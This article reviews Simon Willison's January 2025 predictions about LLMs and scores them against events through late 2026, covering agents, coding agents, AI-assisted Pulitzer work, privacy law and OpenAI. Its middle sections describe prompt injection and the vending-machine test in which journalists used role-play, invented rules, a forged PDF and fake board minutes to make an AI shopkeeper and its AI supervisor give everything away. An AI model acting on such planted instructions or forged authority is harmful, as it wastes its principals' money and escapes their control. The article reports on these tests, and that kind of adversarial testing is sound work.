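# Simon Willison's January 2025 predictions about large language models for 2026, 2028 and 2031

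## What Willison predicted in January 2025

In January 2025 the programmer Simon Willison made ten predictions about large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text, including computer code, in response to a prompt. He gave three of the predictions until January 2026 to come true, five until January 2028 and two until January 2031. He made them on a podcast and wrote up seven of them on his blog four days later.

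Willison is an independent open-source developer and a co-creator of Django, a framework for building websites. His main project is Datasette, a free tool for exploring and publishing data. PyCon's *Simon Willison*, a 2025 conference biography, says he works full-time building data journalism tools around Datasette. He has blogged since 2002, now mostly about LLMs. In *About me*, he says he coined the term "prompt injection" for an attack in which a model follows instructions contained in text it reads, such as a web page.

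### The podcast and its rules

Oxide and Friends is a weekly live show that the computer maker Oxide runs on the chat service Discord and then releases as a podcast. Each January the hosts, Bryan Cantrill and Adam Leventhal, ask their guests to predict what will happen in technology within one, three and six years. At the start of the 2025 episode (Oxide and Friends, 2025), Cantrill explains to Willison that a group of friends had played this game since 2000, with some gaps. For most of that time nobody recorded it, which led to quarrels when someone's prediction came true and the others insisted that everybody had known it all along. Recordings exist from 2022 onwards, and for that year's show Oxide (2022) also put the predictions in a public table and asked people to add or clarify their own.

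Cantrill told Willison that accuracy is not the goal, and Leventhal added that there is no thrill in it. Cantrill thinks predictions reveal more about the present than about the future. His example was the 2022 show, when so many people wanted to forecast the end of web3 (a movement to rebuild online services on cryptocurrency technology) that he allowed each of them only one web3 prediction. He later regretted the limit, because the urge to talk about web3 was the most telling thing about that year. Players who worry that a guess is too safe can add a "parlay", a further condition that makes it less likely to come true.

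The marking is generous. One three-year prediction in the 2022 table was that a server built on RISC-V, an open processor design, would reach a data center "in some shape or form". In 2025, Cantrill remembered a stricter version, that RISC-V would have a meaningful presence in data centers, but still ruled it not wrong because one cloud company, Scaleway, was renting out RISC-V machines. Leventhal had considered it a near miss.

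Willison had never made public predictions before. On 2 January he announced the recording, which took place on Monday 6 January, and warned that looking six years ahead would be "absolute science fiction" (Willison, 2025, *Oxide and Friends Predictions 2025*). He published the written version on 10 January and described the invitation as a chance to leave his comfort zone (Willison, 2025, *My AI/LLM predictions for the next 1, 3 and 6 years*).

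Willison (2026), a feed of the blog's posts about predictions, includes the full text of that post. In a disclaimer near the top of the post, he calls the idea of predicting LLMs over several years "completely absurd" and says he cannot tell what will happen a week from now. The last part has the heading "My total lack of conviction". He is much firmer in between. For instance, he "would be very surprised" if any model in the coming twelve months proved reliable enough to spend its user's money. The disclaimer probably applies much more to the six-year predictions than to the one-year ones.

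### LLMs in January 2025

If Cantrill is right about what predictions reveal, it matters what the people on the show had just been reading about. Much of their discussion was about three recent systems.

One was o3, which OpenAI had announced in December 2024. It was one of a new type of model that does much more computing while answering, a technique Willison called inference scaling and others call test-time compute. The model had done well on ARC-AGI, a test made of abstract puzzles. Willison thought its approach was effective but close to brute force. It tried a great many strategies until it found one that worked, using, by his loose estimate, a million dollars' worth of electricity. A smaller model of the same type, QwQ from the Chinese company Alibaba, already ran on his laptop, where it would sometimes reason in Chinese before answering in English.

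The second was the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released on Christmas Day with open weights, meaning anyone can download the trained model. It had 685 billion parameters, so it needed data-center hardware to run, and it scored above every other open-weights model. Willison was astonished that it had cost only about $5.5 million to train, roughly an eleventh of what Meta had documented for its closest comparable model. Cantrill pointed out that DeepSeek had done this on second-best chips because export rules kept it from getting better ones. He thought it was one of the biggest stories of the year and predicted that 2025 would be the year of AI efficiency.

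The third was Google's Deep Research, which Willison had been trying for a few weeks. Given a question, it drafts a plan, consults dozens of websites and writes a report with citations. Willison, who lives near Pillar Point Harbor in California, asked it for other large brown pelican roosts on the west coast. It found a survey that ranked his harbor second, with an average fall count of 1,481 birds, compared with 3,183 at the Alameda Breakwater.

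Prices were falling fast as well. On Oxide and Friends, Willison calculated that Google's cheapest Gemini model could caption all 68,000 of his photographs for less than two dollars. He also said that the same laptop on which he had run a weak early model two years before could now run a GPT-4-class model. He described recent failures too. Someone had read in an AI summary in Google's search results that the town of Half Moon Bay has a gondola system, when there was only a plan for one. Willison thought Anthropic's model Claude was otherwise amazing, but said it couldn't check spelling.

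In January 2025, models were quickly getting cheaper and better at reasoning, but they still repeated nonsense from web pages as fact. Most of Willison's predictions can be read as judgments about whether those improvements or that flaw would matter more for a given use.

### The ten predictions

People use "agent" to mean many different kinds of LLM system that take actions. Willison predicts failure for only one kind, an assistant that acts semi-autonomously for its user, for example by spending money. He calls this the travel-agent definition because people who describe the idea always seem to start with booking flights. He excludes two other kinds from the prediction. A coding agent writes code, runs it, reads the result and corrects the code in a loop. A research assistant runs many searches and assembles a report, as Deep Research does.

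Willison takes AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do almost any job now reserved for humans. According to a news report he cites, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to define it as a system that can generate $100 billion in profit. "Generative AI" is AI that makes new text, images, audio or video, rather than only classifying or measuring.

| Prediction | Due | Where he made it |
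|---|---|---|
| Agents in the travel-agent sense fail to take off, and people lose a lot of money on them | January 2026 | Post and podcast |
| Coding agents and research assistants are the exception: they work, and research assistants get much better | January 2026 | Post and podcast |
| Someone releases a model trained only on openly licensed or public-domain material, and it flops | January 2026 | Podcast |
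| Someone wins a Pulitzer Prize for investigative reporting done with some help from generative AI | January 2028 | Post and podcast |
| It surprises nobody that most information professionals use LLMs in their daily work | January 2028 | Post and podcast |
| Privacy laws "with teeth" appear, though not from the US federal government | January 2028 | Post and podcast |
| OpenAI is "greatly diminished" as an influential player | January 2028 | Podcast |
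| Good LLM-based search for podcasts exists | January 2028 | Podcast |
| Talented artists use generative AI to make really great art, and a film made partly with it wins an Oscar | January 2031 | Post and podcast |
| If AGI arrives, very bad economic outcomes and mass civil unrest come with it | January 2031 | Post and podcast |

Three of the ten predictions appear only in the podcast, where they came up in conversation, and they should count less than the ones Willison chose to write down. He made the OpenAI prediction on the spot, after Cantrill remarked that nobody had made a one- or three-year prediction about the company. Cantrill predicted podcast search, and Willison agreed, saying he would be shocked if nobody had built a good version in three years. The openly licensed model, which Willison called "vegan" because it is meant for people who refuse other models on ethical grounds,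 was only one of his "potential guesses" for the year. He mentioned it late in the show while answering a question about something else.

Willison changed the wording of some of the seven predictions in the post between Monday and Friday. On air, he said travel-agent-style assistants would be a complete flop. In the post, he expects "a great disappointment" for most of the enthusiasts, which is milder, since a product can disappoint its keenest backers and still find customers. On air, he said the new privacy laws would come from states like California, and in the post he adds that they may also come from abroad. Willison at first named only research assistants as an exception. Coding agents joined the list partly because another guest, Mike Cafarella, described a program that writes code, checks it and tries again if the check fails. Willison agreed at once and said that ChatGPT had been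 doing this since early 2023.

### Why they are hard to score

Willison attached no probabilities to these predictions. Forecasters who do so can use a measure such as the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). If an event given a 95% chance doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.95², or about 0.90. At 60% it is 0.36. Without such numbers a bold guess and a near-certainty count the same, and Willison's list has both. He writes that he believes in coding agents and research assistants "because they're proven to work already", so half of his one-year forecast was close to a description of the present. His prediction against the other kind of agent was riskier, but he chose its terms to suit himself, openly picking "a definition that I can predict won't come to fruition".

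The vague wording makes these predictions harder to judge than the lack of numbers does. A Pulitzer or an Oscar is a dated public fact, so the only dispute would be how much the AI tools contributed. There is no comparable test for whether art is really great, whether a law has teeth, or how far a company must fall before it is greatly diminished. Willison said on air that he didn't see OpenAI holding on to its position as the leading entity in the field. If OpenAI lost its lead but kept growing, that remark would be right, but "greatly diminished" would look wrong.

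The AGI prediction is hard to judge because it is conditional. Willison forecasts that AGI, if it comes, will bring economic ruin and unrest, but he does not forecast that it will exist by 2031. When Cantrill asked whether he thought the AI companies would get there, he said "not really", adding that nobody can know six years ahead. The prediction can be tested only if AGI exists, so riots over lost jobs in a world without it would not count in his favor. By his account, this prediction and the one about art cannot both come true, because nobody makes amazing art once nobody has a job. He called them "rival predictions" in the post and parallel universes on the show.

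## One year: would AI agents disappoint?

Willison's case against agents begins with the lack of an agreed definition. He had gathered definitions from other people and had an LLM summarize them, and he thought a dozen people would give a dozen slightly different answers. Nobody could have scored a forecast about "agents" in general, so he argued about the travel-agent sense, an assistant that acts for its user.

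### Why an assistant with a credit card would fail

Such an assistant makes decisions that have consequences for its user, like which flight to buy, so it has to get nearly all of them right. Willison was confident that unreliability had kept any product of this kind from taking off since ChatGPT came out. But he put more weight on gullibility, his term for a model's tendency to believe and act on whatever text it reads. An assistant that shops has to read pages by strangers, some of whom want its user's money. He imagined an assistant pressing "buy" on the first site that claimed to have the best bargains. On the podcast he gave a worse example, in which a model followed instructions on a web page and ran malware as a result.

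If an assistant botches one booking in a hundred at random, its maker can estimate the cost and pay refunds. Errors caused by gullibility aren't random, because a swindler who finds wording that fools a model can put it on every page he owns, and it will probably fool other copies of the same model too. Improving a model's performance on honest pages does little to prevent this. Willison called gullibility an astonishingly difficult problem, and he didn't expect any model in the next twelve months to improve enough to make the travel agent work.

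This argument shows that giving a model a credit card is a bad idea, but Willison predicted that such assistants would fail to take off. People often buy things they shouldn't, so his prediction also depends on customers seeing the danger beforehand or being harmed quickly.

### Why code and research were different

Willison had seen coding agents work since the spring of 2023, when OpenAI added Code Interpreter to ChatGPT. It runs its programs in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where they can do little damage. By the end of 2024 Anthropic, Google and Mistral had their own versions. Wrong code often fails at once, with a message about what failed, so the model gets feedback without needing a human. An agent booking a hotel gets no such feedback, because a reservation for the wrong week goes through without an error.

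Mike Cafarella, the other podcast guest who discussed this loop, predicted that a weaker kind of agent would last. His forecast barely contradicted Willison's, since Willison quickly agreed with him about code. They differed mainly over whether to emphasize the weaker or the stronger kind.

Willison used his pelican question to make the case for research assistants. Google's Deep Research responded to it with a five-step plan: look for a list of roosts, then for research papers, then for material from birdwatching groups and government agencies, compare the sizes, and check the news. Willison's point was that this took no cleverness, since models could already operate a search tool, think of an obvious plan and summarize the results. He expected Deep Research to get a lot better and to attract competitors.

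A research assistant reads the same untrustworthy web as a shopping assistant and is just as gullible. This matters less because it produces a report with links, which a person can check before acting on it, and a false claim about a subject like pelicans does little harm.

### What happened in 2025

In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent that programmers run from the command line, as the second item in an announcement about a new model. Willison (2025) reports in *2025*, his review of the year, that by 2 December Anthropic put Claude Code's revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. The other big labs released similar tools. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also began offering agents that run on their own servers, so a programmer can describe a task from a phone and come back later to a proposed change.

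The same review cites measurements by METR, a group that tests the length of software tasks that AI models can complete half of the time, based on how long the tasks take humans. The best models of 2024 could handle tasks of under 30 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, could handle tasks of nearly five hours.

Willison called coding agents "proven" in January 2025, but it took him most of the year to rely on one. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, recalls that he had to correct Claude Code too often for it to be a clear gain. That changed with Opus 4.5, which came out on 24 November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models did much the same for its agent, Codex. By early January he was writing less than a tenth of his code by hand. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, includes a developer's account of writing a last line of code by hand in late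 2025, after almost four decades. The coding exception came true early in its year if judged by sales, but only about six weeks before that year ended if judged by the reliability that Willison demanded of travel agents.

Research assistants did so well that they partly disappeared as a separate product. Reports that took 15 minutes or more to produce were popular in the first half of 2025. Willison writes that GPT-5 Thinking and Google's AI Mode then began to give comparable answers in a fraction of the time, and people stopped requesting the slow reports.

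Both kinds of agent gained from the spread of reasoning models, which can plan several steps, use tools and revise the plan as results come in. Labs trained these models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Coding problems come with such checks built in, but it is much harder to write a program that scores how well a holiday was planned. Automatic feedback therefore helped coding agents both while they worked and while labs trained the models, though Willison's post mentioned only the feedback they get while working.

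Companies did sell agents that act on a user's behalf. OpenAI launched Operator, which uses a web browser for its user, less than two weeks after Willison's post, and merged it into ChatGPT in July. But at the end of the year, Willison named coding and search as the two breakout categories for agents.

### The vending machine

Anthropic provided evidence about how AI agents handle money. With a startup, Andon Labs, it set up a small shop in its San Francisco office and put a version of Claude, called Claudius, in charge. Claudius found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. In the first phase it lost money, and employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost. Willison suggested at the time that anyone would be tempted to try this.

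For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, a web browser, a record of what it had paid for each item, and an AI manager named Seymour Cash. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped a great deal. The manager helped less, because although discounts fell by about 80%, Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Claudius was also still easy to fool. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name. Claudius accepted the claim and eventually announced that a human employee named Mihir was the new chief executive. Anthropic never let this version pay for anything itself, and a human had to approve its purchases.

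By then the staff had begun to tire of tricking Claudius, so Anthropic turned to the Wall Street Journal for new adversarial testers. A vending machine stood in the newsroom for three weeks from mid-November. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that Claudius started with $1,000 and could make purchases of up to $80 on its own. The Journal published Joanna Stern's account on 18 December, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313* also gives as the date of the incident.

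In that account, which To Vima republished, the first version of Claudius followed its rules while only a few colleagues were in the chat. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it declared a free-for-all. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. It bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, gave them all away, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

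The second version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with Seymour Cash as its boss, and for a while it refused requests for lower prices. Long then came back with a PDF "proving" that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun, and with minutes of an invented board meeting that had suspended Seymour's powers. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

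Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as the conversation grew longer. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the test, also said that this model had fewer guardrails than the Claude that customers use, and that the company had added no new defenses against manipulation. A commercial product would probably have resisted longer, and most customers are less determined than a newsroom trying to get a free PlayStation. But a shopping assistant on the open web will meet people who profit from fooling it. The test tried the obvious remedies, a better model and a supervisor, and one forged document got past both. Anthropic suspects that the problem comes from training models to be helpful, which makes them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If that is right, Willison had good reason to doubt that a year of ordinary progress would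 fix gullibility.

### Half right, very bad or right on the money

Willison assessed his own forecast three times within a week. On 31 December 2025 he called it half right, because the science-fiction assistant that does anything you ask had not arrived but useful agents had. He now used "agent" to mean an LLM that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal, a definition he had adopted in September because he was fed up with avoiding the word. On 6 January, a few hours before the next predictions episode, he wrote in *Oxide and Friends Predictions 2026, today at 4pm PT* that with hindsight he "did very badly". On the episode he said he had got the "year of agents" wrong but had "nailed" the exceptions. Cantrill thought the forecast was "right on the money".

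The harshest remark is little evidence about agents in particular, because it covers the whole list, including an Oscar prediction that Willison already knew was out of date. Cantrill's reading is the fair one if agents are defined as Willison defined them in early January 2025, since assistants of that kind did not take off that year. Willison's forecast that people would lose a lot of money chasing agents is harder to defend. A thousand dollars' worth of snacks and wine is hardly a lot of money, and the best-known agent of the year was earning revenue at a rate of a billion dollars a year.

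The case for "wrong" is that a coding agent is a general-purpose agent, as Willison later pointed out. An agent that writes and runs programs can at least attempt whatever a person can do by running programs, so the forecast's exception for coding agents was far bigger than it looked in January 2025. In November 2026, for example, Willison gave Claude access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and it located the source of a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimeters, which few people would call a coding task. A headline saying that agents fail to happen was a poor fit for a forecast with such a large exception.

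Still, finding a beep doesn't commit anyone to a purchase. Willison also argued later that code suits agents because programmers can undo mistakes, and this explains the split better than generality does. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files and can restore them. Money is usually harder to recover, though the Journal did return the PlayStation. Coding agents can also do lasting damage. As Willison notes, one could wipe a home folder, or a prompt injection could make it give away passwords, which is why most ask permission before almost every action. Agents on a company's server can't damage a personal computer, so they can run without asking.

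Coding agents also expose the gap in his argument, because people adopted them even though they are gullible too. Willison himself often turns off their permission requests. Nothing has gone wrong for him yet, and he regards that as the problem. He borrows a comparison from the security researcher Johann Rehberger to NASA, which had enough successful launches with a known fault that it stopped taking the fault seriously, until the Challenger shuttle was lost in 1986. Gullibility probably matters most where a mistake is expensive and hard to reverse, as it often is with shopping and travel.

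### From January to December 2026

In January 2025 Willison was still arguing about whether agents would work, but by January 2026 he took coding agents for granted and predicted the consequences. Within a year, he expected that nobody would be able to deny that LLMs write good code, the industry would solve sandboxing, and coding agents would have a security disaster comparable to the Challenger disaster. Within three years, somebody would build a web browser mostly with AI, and programmers would know whether AI coding had ruined their careers or made them more valuable. Within six, typing code for a living would be as obsolete as punch cards. He also forecast an outstanding breeding season for New Zealand's kākāpō parrots, though the official show notes, Oxide and Friends' *Predictions 2026!!*, omit it. His list did not include assistants that book flights. Three weeks later a developer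 used a single agent to build a basic working browser in three days, and Willison raised his browser forecast to a production-grade one.

In September Willison judged the new one-year predictions "pretty unambitious". In *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026), he thinks the one about good code has come true. The predicted security disaster, in which attackers hijack coding agents and cause economic damage, had not happened in the form he expected. In January he had admitted that every six months he predicted a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, and that he had been wrong each time. Either the precautions work better than he thinks or everyone has been lucky, but we can't tell which from his record.

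Prompt injection remains unsolved. Much of the effort goes into limiting what a deceived agent can access. Willison counted about 40 of 277 sessions that touched on sandboxing or agent security at the conference where he spoke in September.

Few people let agents spend their money. On Black Friday 2026, more than half of shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150, according to Manic (2026) in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*. Retailers had spent the year preparing their sites for agents, according to Wahba (2026) in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*. Although 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them.

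Distrust can't be the whole explanation, because 23% is far more than 0.016%. Some retailers also keep agents out. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes retailers as split on whether to admit them, with Amazon blocking agents from other companies. The count of orders also leaves out purchases that an agent influenced but a human completed, and PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) reports that retailers have no good way to trace those. But Willison's prediction was about assistants that act for their users, and by that measure it has now held for almost twice as long as the one year it covered.

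Meanwhile, coding agents have gone much further than he expected. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. A video for investors the next month, from which Willison (2026) extracted a transcript, described how Anthropic got Claude running on AMD's chips. Moving Claude to a new make of chip used to take dozens of engineers months, but Anthropic's model Mythos did it in three days with almost no human help.

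Willison now counts three turning points in twelve months. Coding agents became reliable in November 2025. The second came in June and July 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and what Willison calls "Fable class" models, which can solve a problem by brute force if the user defines a goal and provides the right tools. The third came in September and October, when models became good at 3D modeling and at designing games that are fun to play. He doubts he will ever go back to typing most of his code by hand. In all of this work he can look at the result and ask for another try, and this is roughly the kind of work he expected agents to do well in January 2025.

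### The openly licensed model

The remaining one-year guess was that somebody would release a "vegan" model and that it would flop. The first half came true in June 2025, when EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text, and two models named Comma that they had trained on it. Each had seven billion parameters and performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of similar size from 2023. That was a success for researchers who wanted to show that this kind of data can produce a competent model, so "flop" seems unkind. But Comma was already about two years behind at release for someone who wanted an ethical replacement for ChatGPT, so Willison's guess was close.

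## Three years: a Pulitzer Prize with AI help, and tougher privacy laws

Willison predicted that by January 2028 someone would win a Pulitzer Prize for investigative reporting "aided by generative AI tools". A small amount of help would be enough. He did not mean that an LLM would write the article, which he considers one of the least interesting uses of these models. He called the prediction self-serving because he was already adding AI features to Datasette and dreamed that a reporter would win a major award with it or a similar tool.

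### Leads and code

Willison argued that LLMs can be useful to journalists even though the models make things up, because reporters deal with untrustworthy sources all the time and getting useful information out of them is a large part of the craft. A reporter can check a tip from a model before printing it, just as they would check a tip from a stranger.

One of the two uses he had in mind was reading large sets of documents. A successful Freedom of Information request might produce 10,000 PDFs, and somebody has to go through them to find out whether they contain a story. An LLM can read them all, copy the important details into a table and suggest where to look more closely.

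A hypothetical example shows how much this helps. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records matter, and a model flags 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 90 records that matter and 495 that don't (5% of 9,900), so reporters have 585 to read. Only about 15% of the flagged records matter, so nobody could responsibly publish the list unchecked, but reporters have 94% fewer records to read.

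The ten records that the model missed are the harder problem, because they are among the 9,415 it didn't flag. If the reporters read 500 of those at random, they would have only about a 42% chance of finding even one. A model like this is therefore much better at finding examples than at producing totals. After checking everything it flagged, the reporters could write that there were "at least 90" such records, but they couldn't give an exact total.

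The other use was writing code. Data journalists need programs to query databases, clean up messy files, collect material from websites and draw charts, but most newspapers have no team of programmers. Willison expected the tools to be robust enough within three years for reporters who can't program. Checking the results is harder than with documents, because a program can run without an error and still count the wrong thing. A reporter who can't read the code has to test it another way, such as by working through a few cases by hand.

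Willison allowed three years because he thought enough people would need that long to learn to use these tools responsibly and effectively. His prediction depended on how fast that skill spread among journalists, and it didn't require the models to improve much.

### The winners of 2024 and 2025

After publishing the post, Willison learned that two 2024 winners had disclosed using AI. That was the first year the Pulitzer Board required journalism entrants to say whether they had used it. According to Nieman Lab's *Five of this year's Pulitzer finalists are AI-powered* (2024), five of the 45 finalists had. Willison added a note to his post saying he thought both winners had used traditional machine learning, not an LLM, but that the disclosures were yet another sign his predictions were less ambitious than he had thought.

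Nieman Lab's *For the first time, two Pulitzer winners disclosed using AI* (2024) shows that he was right about the technology. City Bureau and the Invisible Institute, two Chicago nonprofits, won a Pulitzer for a series on how the city's police handled the cases of missing and murdered Black women. Trina Reynolds-Tyler of the Invisible Institute had started building a tool called Judy in 2021 to search thousands of police misconduct files. About 200 volunteers labeled files by hand to train Judy, which identified 54 allegations related to missing persons over about four years.

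The other winner, the New York Times, looked for craters left by 2,000-pound bombs in parts of Gaza that Israel had marked as safe for civilians. Its reporters labeled craters by hand in satellite images to train a program to recognize them, then removed false positives such as shadows and bodies of water. That left more than 200 craters in southern Gaza. The Times wrote that Israel had probably dropped more of these bombs than its reporting captured, so the count is a minimum, like the "at least" in the example above.

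Both teams had to train a model to answer a single question, and the labeling took a lot of human work. An LLM can start from an instruction in plain English. If it does the job well enough, a small newsroom can try the same kind of search on a deadline.

None of the AI use disclosed for the 2025 Pulitzers involved generative AI. *AI and the mark of finding the truth in the 2025 Pulitzer* (Ngọc Vân, 2025) counts one winner and three finalists who said they had used AI. The winner, the Wall Street Journal, analyzed more than 41,000 of Elon Musk's posts and interactions on X to show how his focus had shifted from Tesla and internet culture to immigration and politics. It used embedding models, which turn a text or an image into a list of numbers so that items with similar meanings get similar numbers. These models are related to LLMs but don't generate text, and the data journalist John West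 said the team had used no generative AI.

One of the finalists came close to what Willison had in mind, though it used older tools. *Lethal Restraint*, a three-year investigation by the Associated Press and its partners, examined deaths after police used force that isn't supposed to kill. The team collected more than 200,000 pages of court records, death certificates and other documents, many handwritten or badly scanned, and used Amazon's Textract software to turn them into text. Sean Mussenden, a data editor on the project, said the team never published the software's output without several rounds of checking.

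### The winners of 2026

In 2026 five Pulitzer winners and three finalists disclosed using AI, according to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI*, which cites Nieman Lab. That was a record, but only out of three years, and the total had dropped from five to four in 2025. The bigger change was that entrants used LLMs more often, mainly to get through large sets of documents faster.

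The Associated Press won the prize for international reporting with an investigation that found American technology companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance system (Kang, 2025). The evidence included tens of thousands of leaked emails and databases from a Chinese surveillance company, and tens of thousands of pages of confidential corporate and government documents (Associated Press, 2025). The reporters spoke to more than 100 sources and used an LLM to search the leaked material, which is almost exactly the first use that Willison described. A search like this leads a reporter to an original document, so a false lead wastes some time but shouldn't get into print. Missing a document is more serious, since nobody knows to look for it.

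The Minnesota Star Tribune won for its breaking news coverage of the shooting at Annunciation Catholic Church in Minneapolis in August 2025. The shooter had posted a video of journal pages, and nobody in the newsroom could at first identify the language. The Human2AI's *Star Tribune AI translation investigation* (2025) describes how Dana Chiueh, an engineer at the paper, uploaded screenshots of the pages to ChatGPT. The text turned out to be English written in Cyrillic letters. Four journalists then worked through the entries with ChatGPT. The work was slow because ChatGPT sometimes produced wrong words or repeated itself where the handwriting was illegible.

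The journalists then asked Giulia Dossi, who teaches Russian at St. Olaf College, to check the result. She recalls in the college's *Oles in the News* that they had already run the journal through AI when they contacted her. This was a good job to give an LLM, since an expert could compare its version with the original line by line. The example also shows how much faster an LLM can be than Judy, which needed years of preparation.

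The New York Times used its model in the opposite order. Its reporters first sorted the crypto cases of the Securities and Exchange Commission (S.E.C.), the US financial regulator, by hand, then had GPT-5 check their work. They could then review any case where its answer differed from theirs. The main risks are that the reporters and the model make the same mistake, or that a reporter replaces a right answer with the model's wrong one.

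The Wall Street Journal, a finalist, used an internal LLM to summarize thousands of public documents about floods in Texas. None of these four newsrooms reported using an LLM to write code, Willison's other suggestion. Reporters may not think they need to disclose help with a short script, or some of the other four entrants may have mentioned doing so.

### Whether the prediction came true

Willison wrote "a piece of investigative reporting" and did not mention a prize category. If any category counts, the Associated Press fulfilled the prediction when the Board announced the prizes on 4 May 2026. A stricter reader might count only the Investigative Reporting category, where The Pulitzer Prizes' *The 2026 Pulitzer Prize Announcement* (2026) lists the New York Times as the winner.

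The Times won the Pulitzer for stories about President Trump's conflicts of interest. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of The New York Times* reprints them, including one about how the S.E.C. retreated from cases against crypto firms after Trump returned to office. The agency tried to cut a $125 million penalty against the company Ripple to $50 million, but the judge refused. Hester Peirce, who leads the S.E.C.'s crypto task force, told the Times that the agency should never have brought many of these cases. The Decoder does not name the story that GPT-5 helped with, but no other winning story seems to fit. The prediction therefore almost certainly came true in the strict sense as well, about 20 months early.

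The strict case rests on a very small contribution from GPT-5, and the Times would probably have won without it. That doesn't count against Willison, who predicted only "a small amount of assistance from LLMs". The Associated Press's work is better evidence for his reasoning, because its reporters used an LLM to search more documents than they could comfortably read.

He seems to have been too cautious about the timing. The Associated Press published its investigation in September 2025, eight months after his prediction. He had allowed three years for the skill to become widespread, but a single newsroom with that skill could win the prize.

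The Board still requires journalism entrants to disclose any use of AI, and from next year it will require the same for books. Marjorie Miller, who administers the prizes, said news organizations now accept that "AI is here to stay". She also gave writing and editing stories as examples of where it might not be appropriate, which is close to Willison's own view. The count is probably a minimum, since it depends on what entrants choose to report. Miller said in 2024 that earlier winners may have used simple machine learning before anyone asked.

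### LLMs in everyday office work

Willison's wider prediction was that by January 2028 it would surprise nobody if most information professionals used LLMs in their daily work. The prizes can't show whether he was right, because prize-winning newsrooms are not typical workplaces.

Gallup's survey of American workers, published in January 2026, is a better test. It found that 12% used AI at work every day and about a quarter used it at least a few times a week. Among people whose jobs allow remote work, a rough stand-in for information workers, about 40% used it at least a few times a week. Gallup asked about AI in general, so the numbers for LLMs alone may be slightly lower. If "daily" means every day, most of these workers used AI much less often than that.

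But Gallup interviewed them in the autumn of 2025, when coding agents were only just becoming reliable and use had been rising quickly. Willison also predicted only that widespread use would be unsurprising, which is a much easier test to pass. It would be odd in late 2026 to be surprised that an analyst or a lawyer uses ChatGPT. He will probably be right about the lack of surprise, and use has another year to grow.

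### Privacy laws

Willison's privacy prediction starts from public distrust of technology companies. Many people believe the conspiracy theory that Apple listens through their phones' microphones to target ads, and he has given up hope of dispelling it. Many also refuse to believe AI companies' firm denials that they train models on what users type. He thought the industry would benefit enormously from a law that made clear what happens to this data. He also wanted stricter rules on targeted advertising and on how long companies keep data. He didn't expect the federal government to pass laws effectively over the next four years, so he looked to the states and other countries.

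California is the obvious place to test this. Since January 2026, the state has required businesses to assess the risks before they use personal data in certain ways, such as training a system that will make important decisions about people. In September 2025, its privacy agency fined Tractor Supply, a chain of farm and garden stores, $1.35 million, partly for not properly letting customers opt out of the sale of their data. The fine was less than an hour's worth of the company's sales, which are almost $15 billion a year.

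The state's Delete Act is tougher. It lets Californians use a single request to have their data deleted by all registered data brokers, which are companies that trade in personal data. Brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026, and the penalty is $200 per request for each day of delay. A broker that ignored 1,000 requests for 30 days would owe $6 million. But California passed the act in 2023, so Willison can claim credit only for expecting this kind of law to start to hurt companies.

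Much larger sums have come from older laws. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle claims that it had unlawfully tracked people's locations and private searches and collected face and voice data. A state can evidently make a privacy violation very expensive without new legislation. This supports Willison's focus on the states rather than Congress, but not his forecast of new laws.

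Europe has been moving toward looser privacy laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" that would narrow the definition of personal data and make it easier for companies to train AI on such data. The proposal would also get rid of many cookie banners. Willison had hoped that stricter privacy laws wouldn't produce a new generation of them.

In the United States, politicians who want a single national AI policy have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure that would have done so from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order targets AI laws rather than privacy laws in general, but California's rules on automated decisions are arguably both.

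So far Willison has been right about where in the United States new privacy laws would appear, and at least partly right that they would be strongly enforced. His prediction about other countries looks weaker. None of these measures settles whether a chatbot company may train on its users' conversations, the question that led him to expect new laws.

### OpenAI and podcast search

Willison also expected OpenAI to be greatly diminished by January 2028. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and two of the four newsrooms described above used OpenAI's models. OpenAI has lost the top position, but it is not greatly diminished. With 13 months left, this currently looks like his worst three-year prediction.

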